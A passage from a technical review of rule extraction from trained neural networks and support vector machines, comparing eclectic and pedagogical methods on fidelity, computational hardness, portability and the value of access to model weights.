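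There is also little evidence on whether people understand such rules correctly. Padalkar and colleagues cite experiments by Lage and others in which people found larger rule sets harder to interpret, but the experiments concern the size of rule sets, not misleading names. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic explanation with deep learning and found few with human subjects.

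Padalkar and colleagues propose adding a class without retraining the network, by writing a rule such as "beach if sand and water" that uses features the network has already learned. This would depend heavily on the filters being labeled correctly. A wrong label does not affect the accuracy of a rule that FOLD-SE-M learns, because the algorithm uses only which filters are on, but a rule that a person writes from the labels could be wrong as a result.

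## Whether access to the weights makes the rules more faithful

The usual argument for placing more trust in eclectic rules rests on two premises, both of which need qualifying: eclectic methods use the network's interior, and methods that use the interior reflect the network better than methods that use only its outputs. Ables and colleagues make this argument for their intrusion-detection rules.

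A method described as using the network's interior may make very little use of it. With trees of unlimited size, the algorithm by Ables and colleagues learns from the same data as a pedagogical method, and Re-RX in effect learns from the true labels.

Whether access to the weights leads to better rules depends on what "better" means. Fidelity measures only how well the rules match the network's answers, so any set of rules is equally faithful to two networks that classify every input alike, even if their weights differ.

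### What queries can and can't find

Sixteen queries are enough to list the first example network's output for every possible binary input. Anyone with that list can calculate the exact fidelity of any rule set, and knowing the weights wouldn't change the result. Access to the weights therefore adds nothing to fidelity when queries and computing time are unlimited. This also holds for larger networks with binary inputs, although the list soon becomes too long to write down.

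In practice, queries are limited. Take a unit with 20 binary inputs, a weight of 1 on each, and a threshold of 19.5. It switches on only when all 20 inputs are 1, which is one case in 1,048,576. A thousand random queries have about a 0.1% chance of including that case. If they miss it, every answer is "off", and a rule learner would conclude that the unit never switches on. The rule is obvious from the weights, because all 20 inputs add up to 20, which exceeds the threshold, and any 19 of them fall short.

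Suppose a unit has 20 inputs, k of its weights are 1, the rest are −1, and the threshold is k − 0.5. The unit switches on only when the k inputs with positive weights are 1 and all the others are 0, so setting every input to 1 fails if any weight is −1. Each unsuccessful query rules out only one pattern, so if all patterns are equally likely, even the best strategy needs about 524,000 queries on average to find the right one. Someone who can see the weights can find it by reading their signs.

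However, missing this case hardly affects fidelity, because a rule that always answers "off" agrees with the unit on 99.9999% of all possible inputs. If the case were common in practice, ordinary data would probably contain it. A case that makes up 1% of real inputs, for example, has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 500. Access to the weights is therefore most valuable for cases that are rare but important, and average fidelity is a poor measure of that value.

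### A comparison on two networks

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, come closest to testing the effect of access directly. They trained models on data from 19,435 stroke patients to predict death or dependency from 25 clinical variables. They then asked a language model, GPT-6 Astra, to write a formula that imitated each model's predictions. GPT-6 Astra could send any inputs to a tool that returned the model's predictions. The formula could contain linear terms, products of two inputs, and "hinge" terms, which stay at zero up to a threshold and then change linearly.

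For two neural networks, Liu and Yang repeated the task with the weights loaded into the tool. They measured fidelity as R², which is 1 when the formula reproduces the network's predictions exactly and 0 when it does no better than always giving the network's average prediction. R² averaged 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

This difference is tiny and comes from only six runs with each kind of access. The form of the description seems to matter more. Across all the neural networks in the study, including copies with planted flaws, the language model's formulas averaged 0.941 and a standard formula of 42 terms averaged 0.925. The language model's formulas were much longer, with a median of 128 terms over all types of model.

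Liu and Yang report a similar result from an earlier study of simulated networks, where they knew in advance what each network computed. The language model described these networks equally well with or without the weights, as long as it had a tool for calculation.

The results fit the argument that generous query access makes the weights unnecessary, but they come from a language model writing formulas rather than a rule learner. The networks were also small, with at most two hidden layers of up to 32 units, and the tool returned exact numerical predictions, which contain more information than class labels.

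Liu and Yang also planted one flaw, such as an underestimated risk for some group of patients, in each of 24 copies of the models. Using queries alone, the language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. This is encouraging for pedagogical methods, but the affected groups contained 6% to 13% of the training patients, so the result does not show that queries can find a flaw that affects one input in a million.

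### Recorded activations are a weaker kind of access

Most eclectic methods that use hidden units run the training cases through the network and learn rules from the activations rather than from the weights. The rules are therefore based only on how each unit behaves on those cases.

The example network computes "(x1 and x2) or x3". Suppose that x1 equals x2 in every training case. Then "x1 and x2" is the same as x1 in this sample, so a tree that predicts the network's answers can produce "x1 or x3". A tree that predicts h1 has the same problem, because h1 is on in these cases exactly when x1 is 1. Substituting its rule into the rules for the output also gives "x1 or x3".

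| Information available | Rule | Fidelity on the sample | Fidelity on all 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's answers on the sample | x1 or x3 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Hidden activations on the sample | x1 or x3 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Answers on the sample and to two extra queries | (x1 and x2) or x3 | 100% | 100% |
| Weights | (x1 and x2) or x3 | 100% | 100% |

One of the two extra queries sets only x1 to 1, and the other sets only x2 to 1. The network outputs "no" for both, and C4.5 can then recover the whole function. The weights lead to the same rule, because h1 has a threshold of 9 and each of the two inputs contributes only 6.

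Using the weights only to select inputs, as DEDEC does, would not be enough here. Both x1 and x2 have large weights, so the rule learner would receive both, but nothing would lead it to use more than one of them. To benefit from the weights, a method has to use them when it writes or checks the rules, as SUBSET does. Alternatively, it could run new inputs through the network and record the activations, but the new inputs would then solve the problem even without the activations.

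Whether the mistake matters depends on why x1 and x2 are equal. If they record the same fact, they will never differ in a real case, and "x1 or x3" is a good description. If they are equal only because the sample is small, the rule will fail on new cases.

### How hard the task remains with the weights in hand

Access to the weights doesn't make every part of rule extraction easy. Several results show that parts of it are NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every instance quickly would also solve a huge family of other problems for which no such method is known. ("Quickly" here means in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.)

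Golea's 1996 result concerns only the shortest set of rules in the worst case. It does not show how hard it is to find a somewhat longer set, to match the network on 99% of cases, or to describe the networks that people usually train. Growing a C4.5 tree on the network's answers produces rules quickly, although they may be longer than necessary or wrong on some inputs. Bologna and Hayashi (2018) therefore claim too much when they write, in *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles*, that producing rules from multilayer networks is NP-hard.

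Pedagogical methods can also be slow in the worst case. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, found that learning from queries was more efficient than the conventional search for rules. But according to Diederich, Golea showed that their algorithm does not always run in polynomial time.

The type of rule can matter as much as the type of access. If the unit with 20 weights of 1 has a threshold of 9.5 instead of 19.5, it switches on when at least ten inputs are 1. Ordinary if-then rules need 184,756 conjunctions to describe this, one for each set of ten inputs, while a single M-of-N rule, "10 of 20", is enough. Craven cites a bound by Sethi and Yoo for searches that consider the largest weights first. For 20 inputs, the bound is about 187,000 combinations, so this unit is close to the worst case.

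Alexander and Mozer's method efficiently finds the M-of-N rule whose ideal pattern of weights is closest to a unit's actual weights. Craven notes that for n inputs it needs to compare only about n² patterns. This probably does not contradict Golea's hardness result for M-of-N rules in single-layer networks, because the rule with the closest pattern need not be the best by Golea's standard.

Even checking an extracted rule can be hard. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows that, with all the weights known, checking whether a rule holds for every possible input is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A counterexample is quick to confirm once found, but no method can check every rule in polynomial time unless P = NP.

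The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or not b or c". Wurm builds a ReLU network with one input per variable and one unit per clause, so that the output can reach 1 only if every clause is true. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Because the rule is very simple, all the difficulty of checking it comes from the network.

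Wurm proves a similar result for networks of on-off units whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. Neither result covers the logistic units in the examples.

Craven notes that even the full version of Validity Interval Analysis can fail to confirm correct rules, and Wurm's results help explain why. For the networks Wurm considers, any fast check that never accepts a wrong rule must sometimes fail to confirm a correct one, unless P = NP. But failing to confirm some correct rules is much less serious than having no proof at all. A pedagogical method can prove a rule only by querying every input the rule covers, unless it can assume something about the network in advance.

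Restricting the network can make extraction easier. DIMLP, which Bologna and Hayashi use, connects each unit in the first hidden layer to a single input and gives it a staircase activation function. The network's output can then change only where one of these units moves from one step to the next, and the weights give the exact positions. For example, a unit with a single step, a weight of 2 and a bias of −1 can produce a boundary only at 0.5. The algorithm identifies which of these possible boundaries matter, builds a tree from them and prunes the resulting rules, all in polynomial time.

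DIMLP's rules have 100% fidelity, but only on the training cases. If no rule applies to a new case, the network classifies it without an explanation. If several rules apply and conflict, the network's answer determines which ones are used. DIMLP's fidelity on new cases is therefore not comparable with that of rules used without the network.

Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, use the weights of a network of on-off units to find how the probability of an output depends on some of the inputs. The running time is polynomial in the numerical size of the weights if the number of units per hidden layer is fixed.

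*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that finding a smallest explanation for a single classification is NP-hard for random forests and decision lists as well as for Boolean multilayer networks. Extracting a decision list from a network therefore does not guarantee that the list's individual classifications will be easy to explain briefly.

### Learning from the data instead

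Anyone who only wants a readable classifier could learn rules directly from the training data, without using a network. Zhou recommends this whenever another learning method is more accurate than the network. Bologna and Hayashi consider extraction worthwhile if the network is more accurate than a direct rule learner such as RIPPER.

The experiments described so far gave mixed results. TREPAN beat C4.5 in Craven's experiments and HERETIC at least matched it in Al Iqbal's, but an ordinary decision tree had a higher average F1 score than Re-RX with J48graft. Even the favourable results are not evidence for using the weights, since TREPAN does not use them.

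*Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction* reports that a few features of a data set are enough to predict whether extraction is likely to produce an accurate model. It also finds that the form of the extracted model has a large effect.

Computational complexity gives no clear reason to prefer either extracting rules from a network or learning them from data. Zhou reports Golea's finding that both are NP-hard in many cases. For learning from data, *Inducing Interpretable Voting Classifiers without Trading Accuracy for Simplicity* (2011) proves that finding the smallest set of voting rules that fits a list of labelled examples is NP-hard, even when the labels come from simple if-then rules without negations.

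High fidelity to a good network does not guarantee a good model of the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared three models that predict medical insurance costs. The neural network had an R² of 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model trained on the data had 0.78. A second linear model, trained to imitate the network, had an R² of 0.92 on the network's predictions but only 0.67 on the true costs.

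An R² of 0.92 allows larger differences than 92% agreement between two classifiers does. The network fails to explain 13% of the variation in costs, and the imitation fails to explain 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. If costs and predictions vary by similar amounts and the two errors are always in the same direction, the imitation could fail to explain up to (√0.13 + √0.08)², or 41%, of the variation in costs.

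The exact figures still look odd. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same cases, the difference between their R² values, 0.11, would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove, and adding that correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. It seems unlikely that training missed such a simple improvement, so the imitation was probably not the best linear fit on the cases used for the comparison. Still, to find out whether a network helped, researchers need to compare the extracted model, whether linear or rule-based, with one of the same kind trained directly on the data.

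Eshbaugh also found that the relationship can reverse when the data change. On California house prices, a linear imitation of the network had a fidelity of about 0.65 both in areas with typical incomes and in the richest areas, which were not in the training data. It predicted the true prices less accurately than the network in the typical areas, but more accurately in the richest ones.

Liu and Yang also tested whether extraction could lead to discoveries. They collected 601 unexpected relationships that the language model had reported in their unflawed stroke models. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of variables and 28% for relationships found by scanning the training data with regression. The comparison with regression is not quite fair, because that list was shorter and contained only the strongest candidates. After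 Liu and Yang removed relationships that were not statistically clear in the training data, the figures were 33% for the language model and 30% for the scan. A faithful description of a model includes the noise the model has learned, so the relationships it describes may not hold in new patients.

### Same answers, different workings

So far, "faithful" has meant that the rules give the same answers as the network. People who want to look inside the network often use the word for a different requirement, that the rules describe how the network reaches those answers.

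The first example network computes "(x1 and x2) or x3" with one hidden unit for "x1 and x2" and another for x3. This network classifies all 16 cases the same way:

g1 = σ(10x1 + 10x3 − 5)

g2 = σ(10x2 + 10x3 − 5)

y = σ(10g1 + 10g2 − 15)

Here g1 means "x1 or x3", g2 means "x2 or x3", and the output is "yes" only if both are on. No hidden unit detects x3 alone, and none detects the combination of x1 and x2. Queries that return only a class can't distinguish the two networks, so determining which of these processes a network uses requires access to its interior.

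HERETIC would have this access, and its trees for the hidden units would differ between the two networks. But substitution and simplification would turn both sets of rules into "(x1 and x2) or x3", and the difference would be lost. A method that leaves the rules for hidden units separate, such as xDNN(ASP), would keep it.

Even separate rules for hidden units can misdescribe how the network computes its answer if they come from recorded activations. Suppose the first network has a third hidden unit, h3, with the same incoming weights as h1 but a weight of 0 to the output. The activations of h1 and h3 are always identical, so C4.5 could use either one in a rule. It might produce "if h3 or h2, then yes", which matches the network's answer on every input even though h3 has no effect. The mistake is visible in the weights, and changing the activations also exposes it. When x1 and x2 are 1 and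 x3 is 0, the answer stays "yes" if h3 is forced to 0 but changes to "no" if h1 is.

Recent work on surrogate models, which are simpler or more accessible models that stand in for the one under study, makes similar distinctions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when an open language model can help to explain a closed one, separates three levels:

- prediction fidelity, where the two models give similar outputs
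- attribution fidelity, where removing the same part of the input has similar effects on both
- mechanistic fidelity, where the two models share internal mechanisms

It warns that two models can give the same outputs while depending on different inputs. In the sample where x1 always equals x2, the rule "x1 or x3" and the first example network agree on every case. However, if x1 and x2 are 1 and x3 is 0, changing x2 to 0 changes the network's answer but not the rule's.

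The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes ways to test whether a surrogate relies on the same reasoning as the original model. One compares the features that matter most to each model's predictions, and another compares counterfactuals, which are changed inputs that would lead to a different answer. The review calls this "internal faithfulness", but researchers can make both comparisons using queries alone. Tests based only on outputs can't distinguish two models that give the same output for every possible input. Such tests are useful mainly because they check the models on altered inputs that the original sample may not contain.

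Attribution fidelity therefore doesn't require the weights, but mechanistic fidelity does. For rules about hidden units, the natural test is to change a unit's activation and see whether the output changes as the rules predict. This is easy for two or three units, but Stan and colleagues list measuring causal faithfulness in large networks as an open problem.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

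The existing comparisons of eclectic and pedagogical methods usually change several things at once. ECLAIRE, for example, combines many sets of rules by voting, while its pedagogical baseline uses a single set. A fair test would use the same trained networks, rule learner, limit on the total number of conditions, and number of attempts to correct mistakes. All the rules would have to end up in terms of the inputs. Only the information available to the learner would vary:

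- **Answers only:** the network's classifications of the training cases and of a fixed number of new inputs.
- **Answers and activations:** the same classifications, with the hidden activations for the same inputs.
- **Answers and unrelated activations:** the same classifications, with activations from an untrained network of the same size.
- **Answers, activations and weights:** everything the trained network can provide, so that the learner can also use the weights to choose new inputs and to check its rules.

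The untrained network is a control because its hidden units also combine the inputs in ways that an ordinary tree can't, and this alone might help the learner with problems like exclusive-or. If its activations improved fidelity as much as the trained network's did, the benefit would come from the extra features and have little to do with how the trained network works.

Researchers could easily measure fidelity precisely, because the network can label as many test cases as they need. Suppose that on 5% of cases, one of two rule sets matches the network and the other doesn't. With 200 test cases, the standard error of the difference in fidelity is √(0.05/200), or about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gains reported for CGXplain. With 10,000 test cases, it falls to about 0.2 points. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on many networks, since a result for one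 network may not apply to others.

They would need at least two sets of test cases, one resembling the real data and one containing rare or unusual combinations of inputs. The examples above suggest that the weights would help more on the second set. A tree trained on the true labels, with the same size limit, would show whether the network had improved accuracy.

Testing whether rules describe the process would require a separate experiment that keeps the rules for the hidden units. Researchers could build networks with known workings, like the two that compute "(x1 and x2) or x3", and add units like h3 that have no effect on the output. They could then count how often each method's rules correctly predict the effect of switching a hidden unit on or off.

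## What eclectic methods give up in generality

Access to the weights is only one of the things an extraction method can demand. Portability covers all of them together, so calling a method "not portable" doesn't reveal what the obstacle is. It is clearer to divide portability into four requirements:

- access to the weights or activations
- a particular architecture, such as a single hidden layer
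- a particular training procedure
- a particular kind of input, such as images or a table of named features

The table shows what the main methods require. It includes C-MLP2LN and DIMLP, which shape the network so that rules are easy to extract, and FidexGlo, a newer algorithm that builds on DIMLP.

| Method | Access | Architecture | Training | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | outputs only | any classifier | any | features it can sample |
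| VIA | weights | activation functions that only rise | any | numbers or yes-or-no values |
| DEDEC | weights | feedforward | any | named features |
| Re-RX | connections left after pruning | feedforward | pruning | named features, preferably some discrete |
| FERNN | weights and activations | one hidden layer | penalty on the weights | named features |
| HERETIC | activations | any number of hidden layers | steep logistic function | named features |
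| DeepRED | activations | any number of hidden layers | any, but pruning helps | few features |
| ECLAIRE | activations | any number of hidden layers | any | named features |
| NeSyFOLD | filter responses | convolutional | any, but sparse training helps | images, with object masks for naming the filters |
| C-MLP2LN | weights | feedforward | penalty that makes units logical | features cut into ranges |
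| DIMLP | first-layer weights | special first layer | adapted to that layer | few features |
| FidexGlo | list of possible thresholds | special first layer, or decision trees | any above that layer | numbers, including pixels |

HERETIC relies on a steep logistic function, so it can't be applied to most networks already in use. ECLAIRE needs only the activations, so it is probably the most portable eclectic method for tabular data.

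A network's owner can easily meet an access requirement. Architecture and training requirements are more serious, because the owner has to replace any network that doesn't meet them, and the extracted rules then describe the replacement rather than the original network.

In their tables, El Mekkaoui and colleagues list 20 of the 35 decompositional methods and 9 of the 23 eclectic ones as changing the network or its training, but none of the 24 pedagogical ones. The eclectic count is probably too low, because they classify DIMLP as working after training even though it has a special first layer.

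### Shaping the network for extraction

C-MLP2LN, which Duch, Adamczak and Grąbczewski published in 1998, uses a training penalty to push the network towards behaving like a Boolean function. A penalty on each weight w that has this effect is

w²(w − 1)²(w + 1)²

This penalty is zero when w is −1, 0 or 1 and positive everywhere else (0.14 at w = 0.5, for example). Adding a multiple of it to the training error draws the weights towards those three values. A unit with weights 1, 1 and 0 and a threshold of 1.5 then computes "x1 and x2".

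*Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks* (Bologna and Hayashi, 2017) lists a thyroid disease result for C-MLP2LN, whose four rules classified 99.36% of the test cases correctly. The paper gives no figure for the same network without the penalty, but the penalty can't have lowered accuracy by more than 0.64 points, since no network can exceed 100%. SSV, a decision-tree method that uses no network, reached 99.33% with three rules, or one fewer correct case out of 3,428.

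Tree regularisation penalises a network for being hard to imitate with a decision tree. The penalty is a constant λ times the average number of tests a case passes through in a tree fitted to the network's answers. The C4.5 tree for the first example network averages 1.75 tests. A network that computed only x3 would need one test but would get 2 of the 16 cases wrong. If training error is the share of wrong answers, the simpler network has the lower total of error and penalty when 0.75λ is more than 0.125, or λ is above about 0.17.

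The tree changes in jumps as the weights change, so ordinary gradient-based training can't use this penalty directly. A second network therefore learns to estimate the average path length from the weights. El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that the resulting tree performs better than one fitted after standard regularisation. They give no figures, and a better tree doesn't show whether the network itself lost accuracy.

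The staircase units that determine DIMLP's possible boundaries are hard to train because a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so its slope can't be used to adjust the weights. Bologna and Hayashi calculate the slopes as if the units were logistic, and use the real staircase only to measure the error for deciding when to stop training.

To extract rules, eclectic methods score each possible boundary by the number of training cases for which it marks a change of class. When pruning the rules, they also move thresholds so that each rule covers more cases.

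On the thyroid data, a group of three DIMLP networks was 99.21% accurate, and the five rules extracted from it were 99.50% accurate. Three other models were trained to tell handwritten fives from eights. Two of them combined many networks, by bagging (training each on a random sample) or arcing (giving more weight to cases that earlier networks got wrong), and the third was a single deep network.

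| Version | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Rule accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 262 |
| Arcing | 99.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 886 |
| Deep network | 99.5% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 879 |

The deep network was the most accurate, but its rules were about two points less accurate than those from bagging. The fidelity figures are also inflated, because they count an image that no rule covers as agreement. If those images are counted as failures, the rules failed to explain 7.0% of the deep network's test cases.

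None of these experiments includes an unrestricted network. The closest comparison is in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, by Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues, which puts a staircase layer in front of image networks based on VGG16. The restricted networks were 99.61% accurate on handwritten digits, 92.65% on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and 92.46% on recognising happy faces. Plain VGG16 networks reached 99.56%, 92.87% and 92.89%. The largest loss is 0.43 points, which is encouraging, but the restricted networks also received predictions from another network that had processed small patches of each image, and this may have hidden some of the loss. Each figure also comes from a single run.

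### The case for generality

Thrun objected to methods that require special networks. Requiring people to design their networks for rule extraction would exclude most existing networks, whose designers hardly considered extraction. This requirement would also discourage representations spread over many units, which researchers often credit for networks' ability to generalise.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues take four desirable properties from Thrun's work:

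- The method works with any architecture.
- It makes no assumptions about training.
- Its rules describe the network correctly.
- Its rule language is expressive and compact.

Thrun designed VIA to meet these aims, and it does well on the first three, but its rules are not compact. For the robot arm, the rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. The first 10 rules covered 30% of the possible positions, 1,000 covered 62%, and 10,000 covered 84%. Thrun also writes that 11 rules cover more than half, which doesn't fit these figures. No finite number of such rules could cover every position, because the boundary is curved and each rule describes a box. Thrun doubted that any technique would turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

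In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, Craven and Shavlik (1999) argued that after almost a decade of research, rule extraction had made less impact than it should have. They thought it could matter to data mining and machine learning as a whole if researchers addressed several neglected issues. They wrote about describing "complex learned models", not only neural networks, which fits their own work on TREPAN. A method tied to one kind of network can't be applied to all of these models.

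El Mekkaoui and colleagues similarly conclude that the most suitable methods for deep networks are those that fit a readable model to the trained network's outputs and work with any kind of model. Researchers designed most of the methods in their review for networks with no more than three hidden layers, and the computation many methods require rises quickly with network size.

This conclusion follows from the first two of Thrun's properties but fits badly with the third, because such models are only approximations, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues accept. Reading the weights is also consistent with Thrun's list. VIA reads all of them and still works on a wide range of networks.

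The usual objection to general methods is that they ignore available information. A bank extracting rules from its own credit model already has the weights, so it gains nothing from a method's ability to work without them. This objection is reasonable if the bank wants to prove a rule or find rare cases, but weaker if it only wants high average fidelity, since it can query its own model freely.

The reply doesn't justify methods that require special training, such as HERETIC and C-MLP2LN. The bank's existing model doesn't contain the information these methods use, so the bank would have to train another model to get it.

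### Support vector machines as a test

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Its decision depends on the sign of

f(x) = Σ a(i) y(i) K(x(i), x) + b

where x(i) is a training case, y(i) is its class (+1 or −1), K measures the similarity between two cases, and a(i) and b are numbers found in training. For most training cases a(i) is usually zero. The others are the support vectors, which lie close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and they alone determine where it runs.

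Diederich argues that most of the reasons for extracting rules from neural networks apply equally to SVMs. An eclectic method can't simply move across, however, because an SVM has no trained hidden units for HERETIC or ECLAIRE to describe. Barakat and Diederich (2005), in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, used the support vectors as the internal knowledge instead:

1. Train the SVM.
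2. Take the training cases that became support vectors and discard their original labels.
3. Label them with the SVM's own classifications.
4. Train a C5 decision tree on them and read off the rules.

This counts as eclectic because queries alone would not reveal which cases are support vectors. They tested it on four medical data sets.

| | Hepatitis | Diabetes | Heart disease | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
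| Training cases | 59 | 247 | 223 | 208 |
| Support vectors | 15 | 85 | 87 | 19 |
| Rules | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Test cases | 73 | 211 | 77 | 208 |
| SVM accuracy | 83% | 95% | 74% | 83% |
| Rule accuracy | 85% | 93% | 82.5% | 82% |
| Fidelity | 96% | 92% | 88% | 91% |

The rules are very short, and their accuracy is close to the SVM's or better. On heart disease, they disagreed with the SVM on about nine test cases and must have been right on about eight of them. Nine cases are too few to conclude much from, and the SVM was right only 74% of the time, so it may have been a poor model.

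Some of Barakat and Diederich's test results may be in the wrong columns. In leave-one-out tests on the training cases, their SVMs were 86% accurate on diabetes and 95% on breast cancer. On the test cases, the reported accuracies are 95% and 83%. Swapping the two test figures would bring them much closer to the leave-one-out results.

Their procedure for measuring fidelity also seems lenient. As printed, it goes on to the next rule whenever a rule's prediction differs from the SVM's, so a case covered by two conflicting rules would count as a match. With so few rules, this probably had little effect.

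It is unclear whether choosing the support vectors helped, because the experiments did not include a tree trained on all the training cases, relabelled in the same way. Leaving out the other cases can make the tree less accurate. Suppose three training cases have two features each: (1, 1) is "no", while (3, 3) and (0, 7) are "yes". The SVM's boundary is the line where the features add up to 4, and only (1, 1) and (3, 3) are support vectors. A tree grown on those two can split equally well on either feature. If it chooses "first feature above 2", it gets (0, 7) wrong. A tree grown on all three cases would split on the second feature, because no single split on the first separates the classes.

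All four SVMs were also linear, so each just compared a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and the method did not use those weights.

The general scheme therefore carries over, since a rule learner still uses information from inside the model. But Barakat and Diederich had to find a new kind of internal knowledge and build a new procedure around it. Pedagogical methods did not require this work. For example, in Diederich's 2008 book on the subject, Martens and colleagues extracted a TREPAN tree and a set of RIPPER rules from an SVM for credit scoring.

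### Fidex and FidexGlo

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) applies the same extraction algorithm to groups of networks, groups of decision trees, SVMs and convolutional networks. This works because each of these models has a known list of thresholds at which its answer can change.

In a decision tree, the thresholds are already there. For SVMs and convolutional networks, they add a staircase layer directly after the inputs and keep its weights fixed during training. The layer standardises each input, and its possible thresholds are

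t(k) = mean + (standard deviation) × (−5 + 10k/Θ), for k = 1, 2, ..., Θ

where Θ is the number of steps. An input with mean 40, standard deviation 10 and 50 steps has thresholds at −8, −6 and so on up to 90. If two cases lie between the same thresholds on every input, the later layers receive identical values and must give the same answer, whatever those layers are.

Fidex explains one case at a time. It starts with an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that most increases fidelity on the training cases the rule covers. It stops when the rule reaches a chosen fidelity, normally 100%, or after a set number of steps. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training case, sorts the rules from most to fewest cases covered, and keeps rules in that order until they cover every training case.

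The first example network has binary inputs, so a rule's conditions can only require an input to be 0 or 1. The case x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = x4 = 0 is a "yes". Of all 16 cases, 62.5% are "yes". Requiring x1 to be 1 raises this to 75%, and also requiring x2 to be 1 raises it to 100%. The resulting rule is "if x1 and x2, then yes". Because Fidex builds each rule separately, it leaves out the unnecessary "not x3" that C4.5 included.

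The older DIMLP algorithm takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of inputs. FidexGlo's time is proportional to the number of inputs and to the square of the number of training cases, which is what allows it to handle images. These are some of the results:

| Problem | Model | Model accuracy | Fidelity | Rule accuracy | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | SVM | 97.1% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 14 |
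| Radar signals | random forest | 93.4% | 98.5% | 94.3% | 29 |
| Handwritten digits | convolutional network | 99.4% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 6,082 |
| Happy faces | convolutional network | 90.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 6,765 |
| Cracks in buildings | convolutional network | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 1,104 |

The results on tabular data are good, but the rules for images are much less useful. There are thousands of them, and their conditions test the brightness of single pixels. For faces, there is about one rule for every four training images, and always answering "not happy" would be right 75% of the time. Bologna and colleagues report that one extraction took about thirteen hours on 128 processors.

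Boutay and colleagues tried to make the conditions more meaningful by including the patch predictions, such as "this part of the image is probably from a truck". On CIFAR-10, this produced 22,233 rules, each covering about six training images. Fidelity on test images was 76.6%, but that figure counts the 24.4% of images that no rule covered as agreement. Among the covered images, fidelity was only about 69%.

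FidexGlo is general partly because it uses very little knowledge of the model's internals. For SVMs and convolutional networks, the thresholds depend only on the means and standard deviations of the training data. Fidex needs the model's answers but not the weights of its trained layers, so it is closer to a pedagogical method that requires a special first layer than to HERETIC or ECLAIRE. Except for groups of decision trees, this requirement excludes most existing models, because the owner has to train or fine-tune the model with the extra layer in place.

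### When only the outputs are available

Many people can access a model only through an interface that accepts an input and returns an answer, so they cannot apply eclectic extraction to the model itself.

TREPAN can still build its tree as usual, but it may need too many queries if the interface charges for each one or limits their rate. With Craven's setting of at least 10,000 cases before choosing each test, even a small tree can require tens of thousands of queries.

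If the interface returns probabilities, a user can get more information from each query. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe distillation methods, which train a tree on the probabilities instead of the final classes. Training then treats a case with a probability of 51% differently from one with 99%, although both have the same class.

Someone who needs to explain only one decision can use a local method such as LORE. It generates similar cases, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree provides a rule for the decision and examples of changes that would reverse it. The rule may not hold for less similar cases.

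Another option is to train a second network to imitate the closed model, then apply an eclectic method to the copy. The copy's errors and the rules' errors can add up. If, on the same set of cases, the copy agrees with the original 95% of the time and the rules agree with the copy 96% of the time, the rules are only guaranteed to agree with the original on at least 91% of cases. Testing the rules directly on the original may show higher agreement. But the copy has its own hidden units, so rules about them may have nothing to do with how the original reaches its answers.
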